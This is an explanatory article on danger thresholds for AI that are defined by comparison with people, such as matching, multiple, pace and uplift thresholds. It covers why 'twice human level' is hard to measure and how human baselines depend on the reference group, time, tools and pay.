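# "Twice human level": danger thresholds for AI set by comparison with people

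## What it means to set a danger threshold by comparison with people

AI companies, governments and forecasters often describe the point at which AI becomes dangerous by comparing AI with people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains how the AI company manages catastrophic risks, for example, requires heavier precautions when automated research makes AI improve as much in one year as it would otherwise have in two. Other thresholds compare an AI with a trained biologist, a professional hacker, a whole research department or the smartest person alive.

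A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which somebody judges that a risk changes and a response is due, such as tighter security, a report to a government or a halt to development. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines the term slightly differently, as an ability paired with the safeguards adequate to it. It reserves "red line" for an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

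A human-relative threshold is a capability threshold stated by comparison with what people can do. Testing for it takes two measurements, one of the AI system and one of people. Many other danger thresholds don't depend on how well people perform. For example, a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed in 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval, and an engineer could test for that without recruiting human volunteers.

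The reference group is the people an AI is compared with, who may be average adults, professionals, the best individual or an entire organisation. A human baseline is the measured performance of such a group on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. If the reference group is expert programmers, for example, the baseline could be the scores of thirty of them who each spent eight hours, with their usual tools, on the tasks the AI attempted. Companies have written thresholds that have a reference group but no baseline. Anthropic names its own research staff as a reference group, but concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that an AI has crossed its thresholds.

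### Four forms of comparison

An AI reaches a matching threshold when it equals the reference group. Under Anthropic's matching threshold for AI research, its models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of the human cost. This is much harder than equalling any one employee. An AI that wrote better code than every engineer at the company would still not reach the threshold if it could not decide which experiments were worth running.

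A multiple threshold is set above the reference group's level by a stated factor, as in "twice as good as the best human hacker" or "twice human level". None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy takes this form. Anyone who wants to use one has to say first what quantity is being multiplied. Suppose the best human hacker finds twenty software flaws in a month and an AI finds forty. The AI has found twice as many flaws, but it may not be twice as good at breaking into computers, since all forty might be easy ones.

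A pace threshold compares how fast a process runs with AI to how fast it ran when people did the work alone. Anthropic's two-years-in-one threshold is an example. The pace can rise even if no AI equals any researcher. Software that took over the dullest parts of everyone's work could speed up a laboratory a good deal while every researcher kept their job.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it, and an uplift threshold is a stated amount of such help. Anthropic's example is AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect. Because the comparison is between people with and without AI help, an AI that is a worse biologist than any professional can still meet this threshold if it gets novices past the step at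 which they usually fail. The example doesn't specify how much help counts as "significantly".

An AI can pass one of these thresholds and remain well short of another, even in the same field. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares two statements Anthropic made on consecutive days in November 2026. In the first, the company wrote that its newest model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. In the second, a securities filing, it declared its pace threshold met, based on models it expected to build.

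### Why people serve as the yardstick

Engineers rate a bridge in tonnes. AI's closest equivalent is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to danger, and the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed widely agreed that nobody should rely on it alone to decide whether a system's risks are unacceptable. A comparison with people is a better guide, for reasons that have more to do with the world than with AI.

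Most safeguards, such as vaults, password rules and fraud checks, are designed to stop adversaries with a human's time, skill and patience. Some of the most important obstacles, though, were not designed by anyone. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons rests on the observation that the main barrier to making them is "scarce human expertise". A team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs would still have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. An AI that could do the specialist's part would remove that barrier, and it matters much less whether the AI would do it twice as well. Human level is therefore a natural threshold for this danger. Anthropic sets the baseline at what the team could have done with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the baseline would change every year as people came to rely on better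 AI.

AI research is a special case because AI progress depends on how quickly people can do the research. A laboratory that relies on human researchers can grow only as fast as it can hire and train them. Once AI can replace them, better AI means more and better researchers, who can make better AI in turn. Anthropic says it looks at AI research before fields such as energy or robotics partly because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats on its list very quickly. But researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, so a laboratory short of computers gains less from an unlimited supply of researchers than one short of people.

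The comparison is also easy to grasp. A minister who has no sense of how much 10^25 operations is has a fair idea of what a trained virologist can do. But "expert" brings a different person to mind for each reader.

Comparing the quality of an AI's work with a person's, task by task, is also a poor way to measure some dangers, because it ignores how many copies of the AI can run. An AI that writes fraudulent letters slightly worse than a competent human swindler would stay below a threshold set at that swindler's level, but ten million copies of it could do more harm than all the swindlers in a country.

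### Where the comparison came from

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic version of this comparison in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

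Good's definition is broader than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed everyone at designing machines would set off the intelligence explosion even if it were bad at other intellectual work, such as writing poetry. Today's thresholds for AI research keep only the part of Good's idea that concerns designing machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the now-standard term "superintelligence", which his 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field that matters. Where Good compared the machine with the cleverest individual, Bostrom compares it with "humans", which could mean typical people, the best people or humanity working together. The choice matters because an AI might outthink any single scientist, yet a hundred thousand scientists with laboratories and a common purpose might still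 outperform it. Writers on AI risk mostly take superintelligence to mean AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, but they disagree about how much "greatly" means and how far above human level the danger begins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, graded AI ability relative to people in *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. This is an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend). Each grade compares an AI's ability in one domain with that of people, especially those who built or operate it, and supports some assumptions about what the AI might do.

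| Grade | Example | What a risk analyst may assume |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman: can do nothing its operators cannot | Computer chess in 1966, against a master | No tactic will come as a surprise |
| Infrahuman: clearly weaker, with some surprising moves | Computer chess in 1986, against a master | A tactic may surprise; the overall level of play will not |
| Par-human: wins some, loses some | A home chess computer in 1991, against a strong amateur | People can no longer count on winning a contest of this ability |
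| High-human: as good as exceptional people | Computer chess just before 1996 | The AI will probably see a strategy that a person sees |
| Superhuman: always wins | Computer chess in 2006 | People cannot fully foresee its moves, and things too hard for people may become possible |
| Efficient: human advice adds nothing | Computer chess around 2016 | The AI sees every opportunity that a person sees |
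| Strongly superhuman: far beyond people, or winning in ways they do not understand | Computer Go in 2017, against masters | The AI may win from a much worse starting position, or faster than people can react |
| Optimal: no better play exists | Computer checkers in 2007 | Performance has hit a ceiling |

The par-human row may matter most to someone deciding when to worry. Yudkowsky pictures a resource that people believe is safe behind a lock "of roughly human ability levels". An AI that only equals people can open such a lock, perhaps by a method nobody had thought of, so the resource stops being safe well before any AI is superhuman.

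The efficient grade is less familiar and has a different use. People who argue about AI risk often predict that an AI would or would not take some course of action. If the AI is efficient in that domain, an analyst can reject any prediction that requires it to overlook a better route to its goal that a person can see. An analyst can't do this with an AI that is only superhuman, because it may win every game and still occasionally make a move that a human master can recognise as a mistake.

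The grades do not always come in the order of the table. Optimal play in tic-tac-toe is not superhuman, because an ordinary person can learn it in an afternoon. An AI with strange weak spots can be strongly superhuman without being efficient. The scale is more careful than "human level", but its reference group is still inconsistent. Four of the chess examples cover the long progress toward master level, while the par-human example uses a strong amateur for comparison.

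Yudkowsky's scale has no grade called "twice human". The lower grades depend on who wins, and the efficient grade depends on whether human advice helps. An observer can often establish these things without defining a unit of chess ability. Multiples apply only in domains with something to count, such as arithmetic, where a computer can do sums billions of times faster than a person. Yudkowsky also advises against the phrase "human-equivalent", because it suggests an AI with a human mixture of strengths, about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic, which seems unlikely.

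### What experts want from a threshold

A grade on a scale can help an analyst think, but a threshold that triggers expensive precautions has to satisfy people who would prefer not to pay for them. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements about AI thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The statement that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average, 1.56. Respondents also wanted thresholds to be "future-proof", meaning frequently updated (1.47), enforceable by governments (1.46) and justified (1.42). There was much less support for the statement that thresholds should be numerical (0.62), and almost a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it.

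Some human-relative thresholds meet these wishes better than others. An outsider can verify that an AI matches experts if somebody has measured the experts and published the result, but checking a comparison with one company's research staff requires records that the company holds. Some thresholds are also easier to justify. The threshold for weapons specialists comes with an explanation of why matching them matters, based on ability to harm, and respondents preferred that kind of basis for capability thresholds (1.05, against 0.61 for studies of uplift). A factor of two comes with no such explanation, so somebody has to say why the danger changes at two and not at one and a half or five. Respondents also firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds by themselves (−1.43), which is how Anthropic set its own.

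The survey shows little beyond what policy specialists wanted in 2024. About 70 percent of the invitations went to members of the OECD's own network of AI experts, and the researchers acknowledge that asking how to design thresholds may have implied that thresholds are a good thing.

### A comparison that disappeared

In September 2026 "Super Intelligence", the most ambitious human-relative term, became an official synonym for AI. President Trump signed an executive order to "replace the term" artificial intelligence with it in federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order defines Super Intelligence by pointing to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis for a privacy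 professionals' association, Dickey also notes that existing legal definitions stay as they were for now.

Under Trump's order, a program that sorts letters in a federal mailroom counts as "Super Intelligence", whether or not it sorts them as well as a clerk. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in December that outside government the word still typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies were still writing "AI". A reader therefore couldn't tell from a federal rule for "Super Intelligence" whether the systems it covers outperform people. The order gave the president's science adviser until November 28 to propose a definition for Congress to enact, and that definition could restore the comparison with people.

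## Whether "twice as capable" can be measured

A threshold set as a multiple, such as "twice the best human", needs a quantity that can double. In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the arithmetic they support, and researchers still use his terms. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Judges at a baking contest can award gold, silver and bronze without implying that gold beat silver by as much as silver beat bronze. On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal differences, but zero is arbitrary. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change as warming it from 20 to 30, yet 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, those two temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice" means the same thing in any unit. A four-metre plank is also twice as long as a two-metre plank when both are measured in feet.

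IQ is not a ratio scale, because a score describes a person's place in a ranking and not an amount of intelligence. Test-makers rank the people who took a test, fit the ranks to a bell curve and then choose the numbers, by convention 100 for the average and 15 for each standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). If they had chosen 500 and 100 instead, an IQ of 100 would become 500 and an IQ of 200 would become 1,167, which is 2.3 times as much. If they had set the average at zero, twice the average would also be zero. An IQ of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion is that far above average, so probably nobody in a world of 8 billion people is.

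### One test, several meanings of "twice"

Suppose an expert solves 80 percent of the questions on a test, and someone proposes that AI becomes dangerous when it is twice as good as the expert. Twice the score would be 160 percent, which is impossible. Making half as many errors would mean scoring 90 percent. The expert's odds of solving a question are 4 to 1, so twice the odds would be 8 to 1, or 88.9 percent. An AI that solved the same questions in half the time, or at half the cost, would still score 80 percent.

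The difference between 88.9 and 90 is small, but the same definitions give very different results on a test where the expert scores only 10 percent.

| Meaning of "twice as good" | If the expert scores 80% | If the expert scores 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the score | Impossible | 20% |
| Twice the odds | 88.9% | 18.2% |
| Half the errors | 90% | 55% |
| Half the time or cost | 80% | 10% |

An AI that scored 30 percent on the harder test would be well past the threshold if "twice as capable" meant twice the score or twice the odds of a correct answer, but less than halfway there if it meant half the errors. A company that had not chosen a definition in advance could pick whichever suited it.

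Even if "twice as capable" has a fixed meaning, the result also depends on which questions the test writers choose. If an expert makes 20 errors on a 100-question test and an AI makes 10, the AI makes half as many errors as the expert. Adding 100 questions that neither can solve raises the totals to 120 and 110. The AI now makes 92 percent as many errors as the expert, though its abilities haven't changed.

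### Chess, where doubling has a meaning

Chess players avoid most of this trouble because they agree on what to count. The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A player with a 400-point Elo advantage has odds of 10 to 1 in their favor. Doubling the odds takes 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points. Draws count as half a win, so these are strictly the odds of scoring points rather than of winning games.

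Elo ratings form an interval scale, so a player rated 2,800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1,400. The formula gives the stronger player odds of about 3,000 to 1. But Gregory Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that Elo ratings are a transformation of Bradley–Terry strengths, which do form a ratio scale. A strength of zero means losing to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against any opponent.

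By this measure "twice the best human" is a modest standard. A gap of 120 points can separate two elite grandmasters, and few people would call one twice as good as the other. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600, some 800 points above the best people. That gap implies odds of about 100 to 1, or between six and seven doublings. The figure is rough because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools of games. Lewis thinks the best programs would never lose to a person, however many games they played. If so, the multiple has no upper limit.

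But he doubts that anybody would call the programs infinitely better at chess. They win partly by finding moves people can't, but mostly by avoiding the clear mistakes a player has to make to lose at that level. Programs make so few errors that they would mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions.

The odds also depend on how well a contest detects differences between the contestants. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob, and that both apply for the same jobs. An employer who can detect a 1 percent difference in productivity will hire Alice nearly every time, so her odds will be enormous. An employer who notices only differences of 50 percent will choose almost at random. Alice's advantage over Bob is the same in both cases, but she would cross a threshold stated in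 odds only with the first employer.

### The case that AI capability has no good y-axis

Lewis, who wrote the essay as a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, argues that nobody has a y-axis for AI capability, meaning a vertical scale on which each unit stands for the same improvement. An analyst has to link a test score to the ability the test was meant to measure, and then link that ability to whatever people care about. Loose links are good enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. Saying that the first is 50 percent better would require both links to be almost as tight as a law of physics. Sometimes they are. Somebody who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. But sprint times don't measure how good a footballer is, even though speed helps.

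Lewis applies this to each of the main ways of measuring AI, beginning with scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. A benchmark score has a true zero, but a model that scores zero isn't necessarily incapable, so doubling the score may not double anything else. Progress can also matter at different points on the scale for different tasks. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99 percent of the time is useless, because nearly all the value is in the last fraction of a percent, but an AI that made scientific breakthroughs on 1 percent of its attempts would already be transformative.

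Vaintrob's earlier essay, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A 20-point jump means that a model has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics or picked up one skill that those 60 problems share. Even ranking models can be difficult. If one model solves 40 percent of the ordinary problems and 20 percent of the hardest, and another solves 60 percent and 5 percent, it isn't clear which is better at mathematics. Combining benchmarks helps less than one might hope because they resemble one another. Vaintrob guesses that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide about as much evidence as three independent observations.

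The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. For each model and benchmark, the index assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped "logistic" curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. With α set to 1, a model that scores 88 percent is two units above the benchmark, and a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

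The formula uses only the difference between C and D. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so the zero is arbitrary and "twice the index" means nothing. Epoch once changed the scale this way. GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, scored 2.7 on the early version and 150 on a later one. Doubling its score gives 5.4 on the first and 300 on the second, and there is no reason the same model should get both scores.

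Lewis goes further and argues that the intervals aren't real either, because they depend on the choice of curve. On the logistic curve, going from 50 to 73 percent is as large a gain as going from 73 to 88. On a straight line that stops at 0 and 100, the first gain is about one and a half times the second. The line and the curve fit the benchmark data about equally well, with R² values (the share of variation explained) of 0.868 and 0.864. Lewis therefore holds that there is no fact about whether the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. An early version of the index put the later improvement at possibly twice the earlier one, while most people had felt it was smaller.

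Analysts could address this problem in two ways, each with a drawback. They could use only questions that separate strong from weak models equally sharply. Each unit of capability would then multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, which would give them an interval scale. But that scale would measure how well models answer test questions, not how well they do what the questions stand for. Alternatively, analysts could stop assuming that every benchmark follows the same curve. They could then use all the data, but they could only rank the models.

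Some quantities need no such modelling. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and researchers can measure their prediction error directly. Lewis compares this with measuring people's reaction times or vocabularies. Both are ratio scales and correlate weakly with intelligence, but somebody who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. The speed of an AI's answers is an even worse guide, since its owner can double the speed by buying more computing power. Time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete, also have a true zero. But Lewis argues that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so each doubling of the horizon may add only the same fixed amount of ability.

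Money is the measure Lewis dislikes least. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows how much more it is worth to them, in a unit everybody understands, though not how much more capable it is. Money is a flawed warning sign because economic effects arrive late and an AI could be dangerous without being profitable.

Lewis's conclusion still allows some comparisons. People can often compare gaps without units. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and almost everybody would agree that the second gap is larger. A threshold could use such a judgement, for example "further above the best expert than the best expert is above a novice". Some forecasters define superintelligence by a multiple of a gap between groups of people. That requires a scale with equal steps, though not a true zero, and Lewis would not accept that the steps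 are equal.

### Replies to Lewis

One reader commented on Lewis's essay that basically everybody who works on these metrics agrees with him. The same reader liked revenue as a measure. Revenue has a true zero, so ratios of revenue are meaningful, but that doesn't make it safe to extend the trend. The reader noted that if the current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

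Another reader objected that temperature, Lewis's model of good measurement, was never simple. A gas thermometer and one that uses electrical conductivity agree only at the two points where they are calibrated to agree. Engineers still get useful measurements by listing the outcomes they need and the things they can measure, then testing whether the measurements predict the outcomes. The reader would drop general capability and ask how likely an AI is to help a terrorist produce a new virus, or to finish a problem that takes a skilled person a week. Lewis recommends much the same. For computer security, he would look at actual incidents, insurance premiums and newly reported software flaws. He accepts that early temperature measurement was also confused, but he thinks AI is harder to measure. Mercury and alcohol expand almost evenly as they warm, so early thermometers roughly agreed, whereas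 measures of AI progress follow curves of quite different shapes. AI also has few fixed points comparable to the freezing and boiling points of water.

A third reply is to define capability relative to a particular goal. For example, someone making a spear has to choose between two sticks, two bindings and two stones, and only one combination works. A maker who chooses at random succeeds one time in eight, and a perfect maker succeeds every time. Here "twice as good" means succeeding twice as often, but nobody can succeed more than eight times as often as chance. If the best human spear-maker succeeds three times in four, no AI can be twice as good.

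The founder of Q16, a company that planned to publish a quarterly assessment of AI, proposed replacing the capability scale with a probability. A panel would answer concrete questions about what changed during the quarter, and the headline figure would be its combined belief about how close AI is to a defined threshold. Probabilities do have a true zero, but somebody still has to define the threshold, and the founder concedes that this is unsolved.

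### A scale made from human rarity

The most developed constructive answer gives up on measuring how much ability a task takes and counts how many people can do it. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define the difficulty of a question as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the whole world population that would answer it correctly and B is the base of the scale. With base 10, a question that everybody can answer is at level 0, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one person in a thousand makes level 3. An AI's level is then roughly the level of the questions it can reliably answer. "Human level" stops being a single point, and an analyst can say instead that a system reasons at a level that one person in a thousand reaches.

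This scale has a true zero, where everyone succeeds, so "twice" has a definite meaning on it. Doubling the level squares the share of people who succeed. If one person in 1,000 can do a task, one in a million can do a task twice as difficult. The ratio depends on where the scale starts but not on the base. When Romero and colleagues fit the scale to data, they add 0.5 to every level, which moves the two tasks from levels 3 and 6 to 3.5 and 6.5, so the second level is no longer twice the first.

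Few questions come with a world success rate, so the scale needs another way to place a new question. Romero and colleagues start from ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which a commenter on Vaintrob's essay had recommended as more like an IQ test than a school exam. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) contains rubrics for 18 kinds of demand that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 and above, with three sample questions per level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. The puzzle may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

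A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Testing an AI on those questions gives a profile of its abilities, which helps predict where it will fail. An AI at level 2 in some ability will probably get a new question wrong if it demands level 4, even if the AI's other abilities are strong. The levels come from written descriptions rather than comparisons among models, so they don't shift when better models appear. They also don't include a comparison with people, which Romero and colleagues set out to add.

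They collected questions from five sources with public human success rates. Two are international school tests, PISA for 15-year-olds and TIMSS for pupils of about 9 to 14. ICAR is a public set of reasoning tests. Nearly 97,000 people took it in its original study, most of them students and about three-quarters in the United States. The UK Biobank health study gave 13 reasoning questions to 168,415 adults. ReliabilityBench has 401 questions, with answers from 189 people in the United States and Britain.

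None of these groups resembles the world population, which includes babies, people who never went to school and people with dementia. So Romero and colleagues asked language models to adjust for the difference. For example, 19 percent of pupils correctly answered a PISA question about walking speed. The researchers gave the models a description of the pupils, the question and the 19 percent figure, and asked what share of all living people would get it right under exam conditions, allowing for age, schooling, health and forgetting. If the estimate were 8 percent, the question would move from level 0.7 to level 1.1.

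Nobody has tested the whole world, so nobody can check that answer directly. Instead, the researchers gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as men or the pupils of one country, and had them estimate the rate for everybody who took the same test. This worked well on ICAR, where the average error was between 3.0 and 4.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for assuming that the subgroup's rate held for everybody. It mostly failed on TIMSS, where the errors ranged from 12.1 to 16.4 points and three of the five models did worse than the unadjusted rate, which had an error of 12.9. All five also ranked the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted rates did.

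The method's accuracy varies by country. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59 for a group of countries that includes the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, no better than guessing, for a group that includes Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues see this variation as a useful measure of cultural distance, but it is also a serious problem for a scale whose unit is the world population, since most people live outside the countries where the method works.

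Errors in percentage points are also a poor measure of accuracy on the rare abilities that matter most for danger thresholds. A 4-point error hardly changes the level of a question that half the world can answer. But if one person in 1,000 can answer it and the model's estimate is 4.1 percent, its estimated level is 1.4 instead of 3. The human data can't correct such mistakes, because they contain so few rare successes. Even a question that only one of ReliabilityBench's 189 people solved would be at about level 2.3.

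The last step is to check whether ADeLe's levels match the estimated rarity. If they did, each level would make success ten times as rare. The fitted factor is about 32 for volume (how long a task takes), 5 for knowledge and 1.3 for spatial reasoning. Going up three levels therefore makes success about twice as rare in spatial reasoning and about 33,000 times as rare in volume. For understanding other minds, the harder levels appeared easier for people, probably because there were too few questions at the upper levels. Analysts can use these factors to convert between abilities, but several come from poor fits, and all depend on the language models' estimates. Even so, comparing a "level 4" in two abilities without converting would be badly misleading.

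### Where the rarity scale ends

Even if all these estimates were perfect, a task that nobody can do would have no level, because its success share is zero and zero has no logarithm. With base 10 and about 8 billion people, a task that exactly one living person can do is at level 9.9, or 10.4 in the version with the extra half level. Changing the base only renumbers the levels, so with base 32 the same task is at level 6.6.

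The scale therefore can't place any AI above the best living person, so it can't measure "twice the best human". Doubling level 9.9 gives 19.8, the level of a task that one person in 64 billion billion could do, and no population that large exists to be sampled. If one AI system were slightly better than the best mathematician and another were centuries ahead, both would be off the top of the scale, which couldn't distinguish them. Doubling works better lower down, but with odd results. About 8,000 people already have at least twice the level of a one-in-a-thousand expert, so an AI could be "twice as good as an expert" and still worse than thousands of humans.

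ADeLe's own levels have no such ceiling. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes "5+" as covering demands beyond the rubric's highest sample questions. Somebody could define levels 6 and 7 that no person reaches, but the distance between them would then depend on their author's judgement and would no longer be tied to human performance.

Large organisations are a problem for the rarity scale too. Companies build airliners every week, but no one person can design and build one. The share of individuals who succeed is therefore zero, the same as for tasks that are beyond humanity. A threshold that compares AI with a whole research department can't use a scale based on individual success rates.

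Rarity is also a poor guide to harm. If 400 people in the world have the expertise to guide a new biological weapon to completion, that ability is at level 7.3, the same level as speaking a language with 400 living speakers. A common skill, such as writing fraudulent letters, stays near level 1 no matter how many copies of an AI are using it.

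## Which people, with what time, tools and pay

A human baseline depends on how testers measure it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about pictures from ten benchmarks, cut each to two possible answers and varied how people saw the picture. In the hardest condition, participants glimpsed it for 80 milliseconds, generally too briefly to move their eyes, and then read the question. In the easiest, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Participants averaged 67 percent in the hardest condition and 81 percent in the easiest. Of twenty AI models that answered the same questions, thirteen scored higher than people in the hardest condition, but only six scored higher than people in the easiest.

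Whether seven of the models were above or below human level therefore depended on a detail that researchers hardly ever report. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one stated a time limit. The original tests may have been careful, but the published descriptions don't give enough detail to repeat them. One benchmark, which asks about small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 99 percent. On a sample of its questions, Kang and colleagues' participants scored 61 percent in the easiest condition, where guessing would score 50, perhaps because they couldn't zoom in.

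*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) judges the quality of benchmarks by 46 criteria, one of which is a human score. But the score means little unless readers know which people were tested and what time, tools and pay they were given, because each of these choices can make human level easier or harder for an AI to reach.

| Choice | Makes human level harder to reach | Makes it easier to reach |
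|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Specialists in the exact subject, or a large organisation | Whoever volunteers |
| Time | As long as the work really takes | A few minutes |
| Tools | The internet and professional software | Pen and paper |
| Training | Practice and worked examples | Instructions only |
| Pay | Bonuses for good answers | A flat fee, however careless the work |
| Test conditions | The same questions, answer format and attempts for both | Extra attempts for the AI |
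| Cost of the AI | No more than the person's wage | Any amount |

### From the average adult to a whole research field

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has published proposals at both ends of the range of reference groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with ordinary adults. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the full breadth of human mental ability. The paper proposes testing AI systems in ten areas, including memory, attention, reasoning and social understanding, and giving the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

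They want a broad sample because they are interested in the full range of human ability. They limit it to educated adults because real-world work requires knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, and usually through formal education. Their average person is therefore harder for an AI to match than the average on the world-population scale, which counts everybody.

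For each area, the researchers would report the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms. An AI that beats the median in all ten areas can, in their words, match "at least 50% of the human sample". This understates the AI's performance, because far fewer than half of people are above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but most adults would still fail a threshold set at "the average adult in every area". A dangerous AI could also fail it, for example if it were an outstanding hacker with poor social understanding.

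Professionals are a more natural reference group for many dangers, but they are harder to define. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, warn that "expert" can cover people whose expertise has little to do with the threat. In their invented example of a panel of biologists, the microbiologists average 71 percent on questions about modifying pathogens but 58 percent on questions about delivering them. An AI that scored 65 percent on both would do worse than these microbiologists on modification and better on delivery.

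The best human score depends on how many people take the test. On a bell curve, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average (an IQ of roughly 138), and the best of 10,000 about 3.9 (roughly 158). Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to match the highest human score in every area, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate, so their most demanding example uses the 99th percentile instead. They acknowledge that even a representative sample would probably miss some of what people can do. So in a threshold of "twice the best human", both "twice" and "best human" are hard to define.

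The largest comparison groups are organisations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the Burnell paper, also uses the median person as the standard for AGI. Its standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually any task, perhaps in a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that would mean outperforming 200,000 person-years of skilled work in one year.

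The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Like the 2023 date in Anthropic's weapons threshold, this limit stops the standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without it, the experts could even build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and then no AI could ever outperform people. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling an AI superintelligent once help from a large group of people no longer improved its performance. They rejected this partly because it could set the standard much higher.

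This definition has a reference group but can never have a measured baseline, because nobody can hire 20,000 experts for ten years and take away everything invented since 2010. It also leaves a wide gap between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but no higher, would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. Such an AI could do the work of a weapons specialist or an AI researcher, the abilities that Anthropic's matching thresholds describe, and still perform worse than the hypothetical group of experts.

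### Giving people a fair chance

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, people scored about 9 points higher on simple tasks when they could look for as long as they wanted. For dangerous abilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing people under conditions like a real attacker's where possible. A group that wants to make a weapon may have months, so a baseline from people who had one afternoon would overstate the AI's ability relative to that group's.

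Tools are harder to match. Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI system with whatever tools its makers built into it, because that is how people will use it. They admit that this is like deciding a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator. Psychologists usually don't let the people they test use such tools. If the AI can run computer programs and the people can't, the AI may score higher for that reason alone.

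AI is the most awkward tool to allow or forbid. McCaslin and colleagues' hypothetical panel may use the internet but not AI assistants. That makes sense for measuring what people can do alone, but by late 2026 many professionals do much of their work with AI, so a panel without it is less and less like the workforce an AI would compete with.

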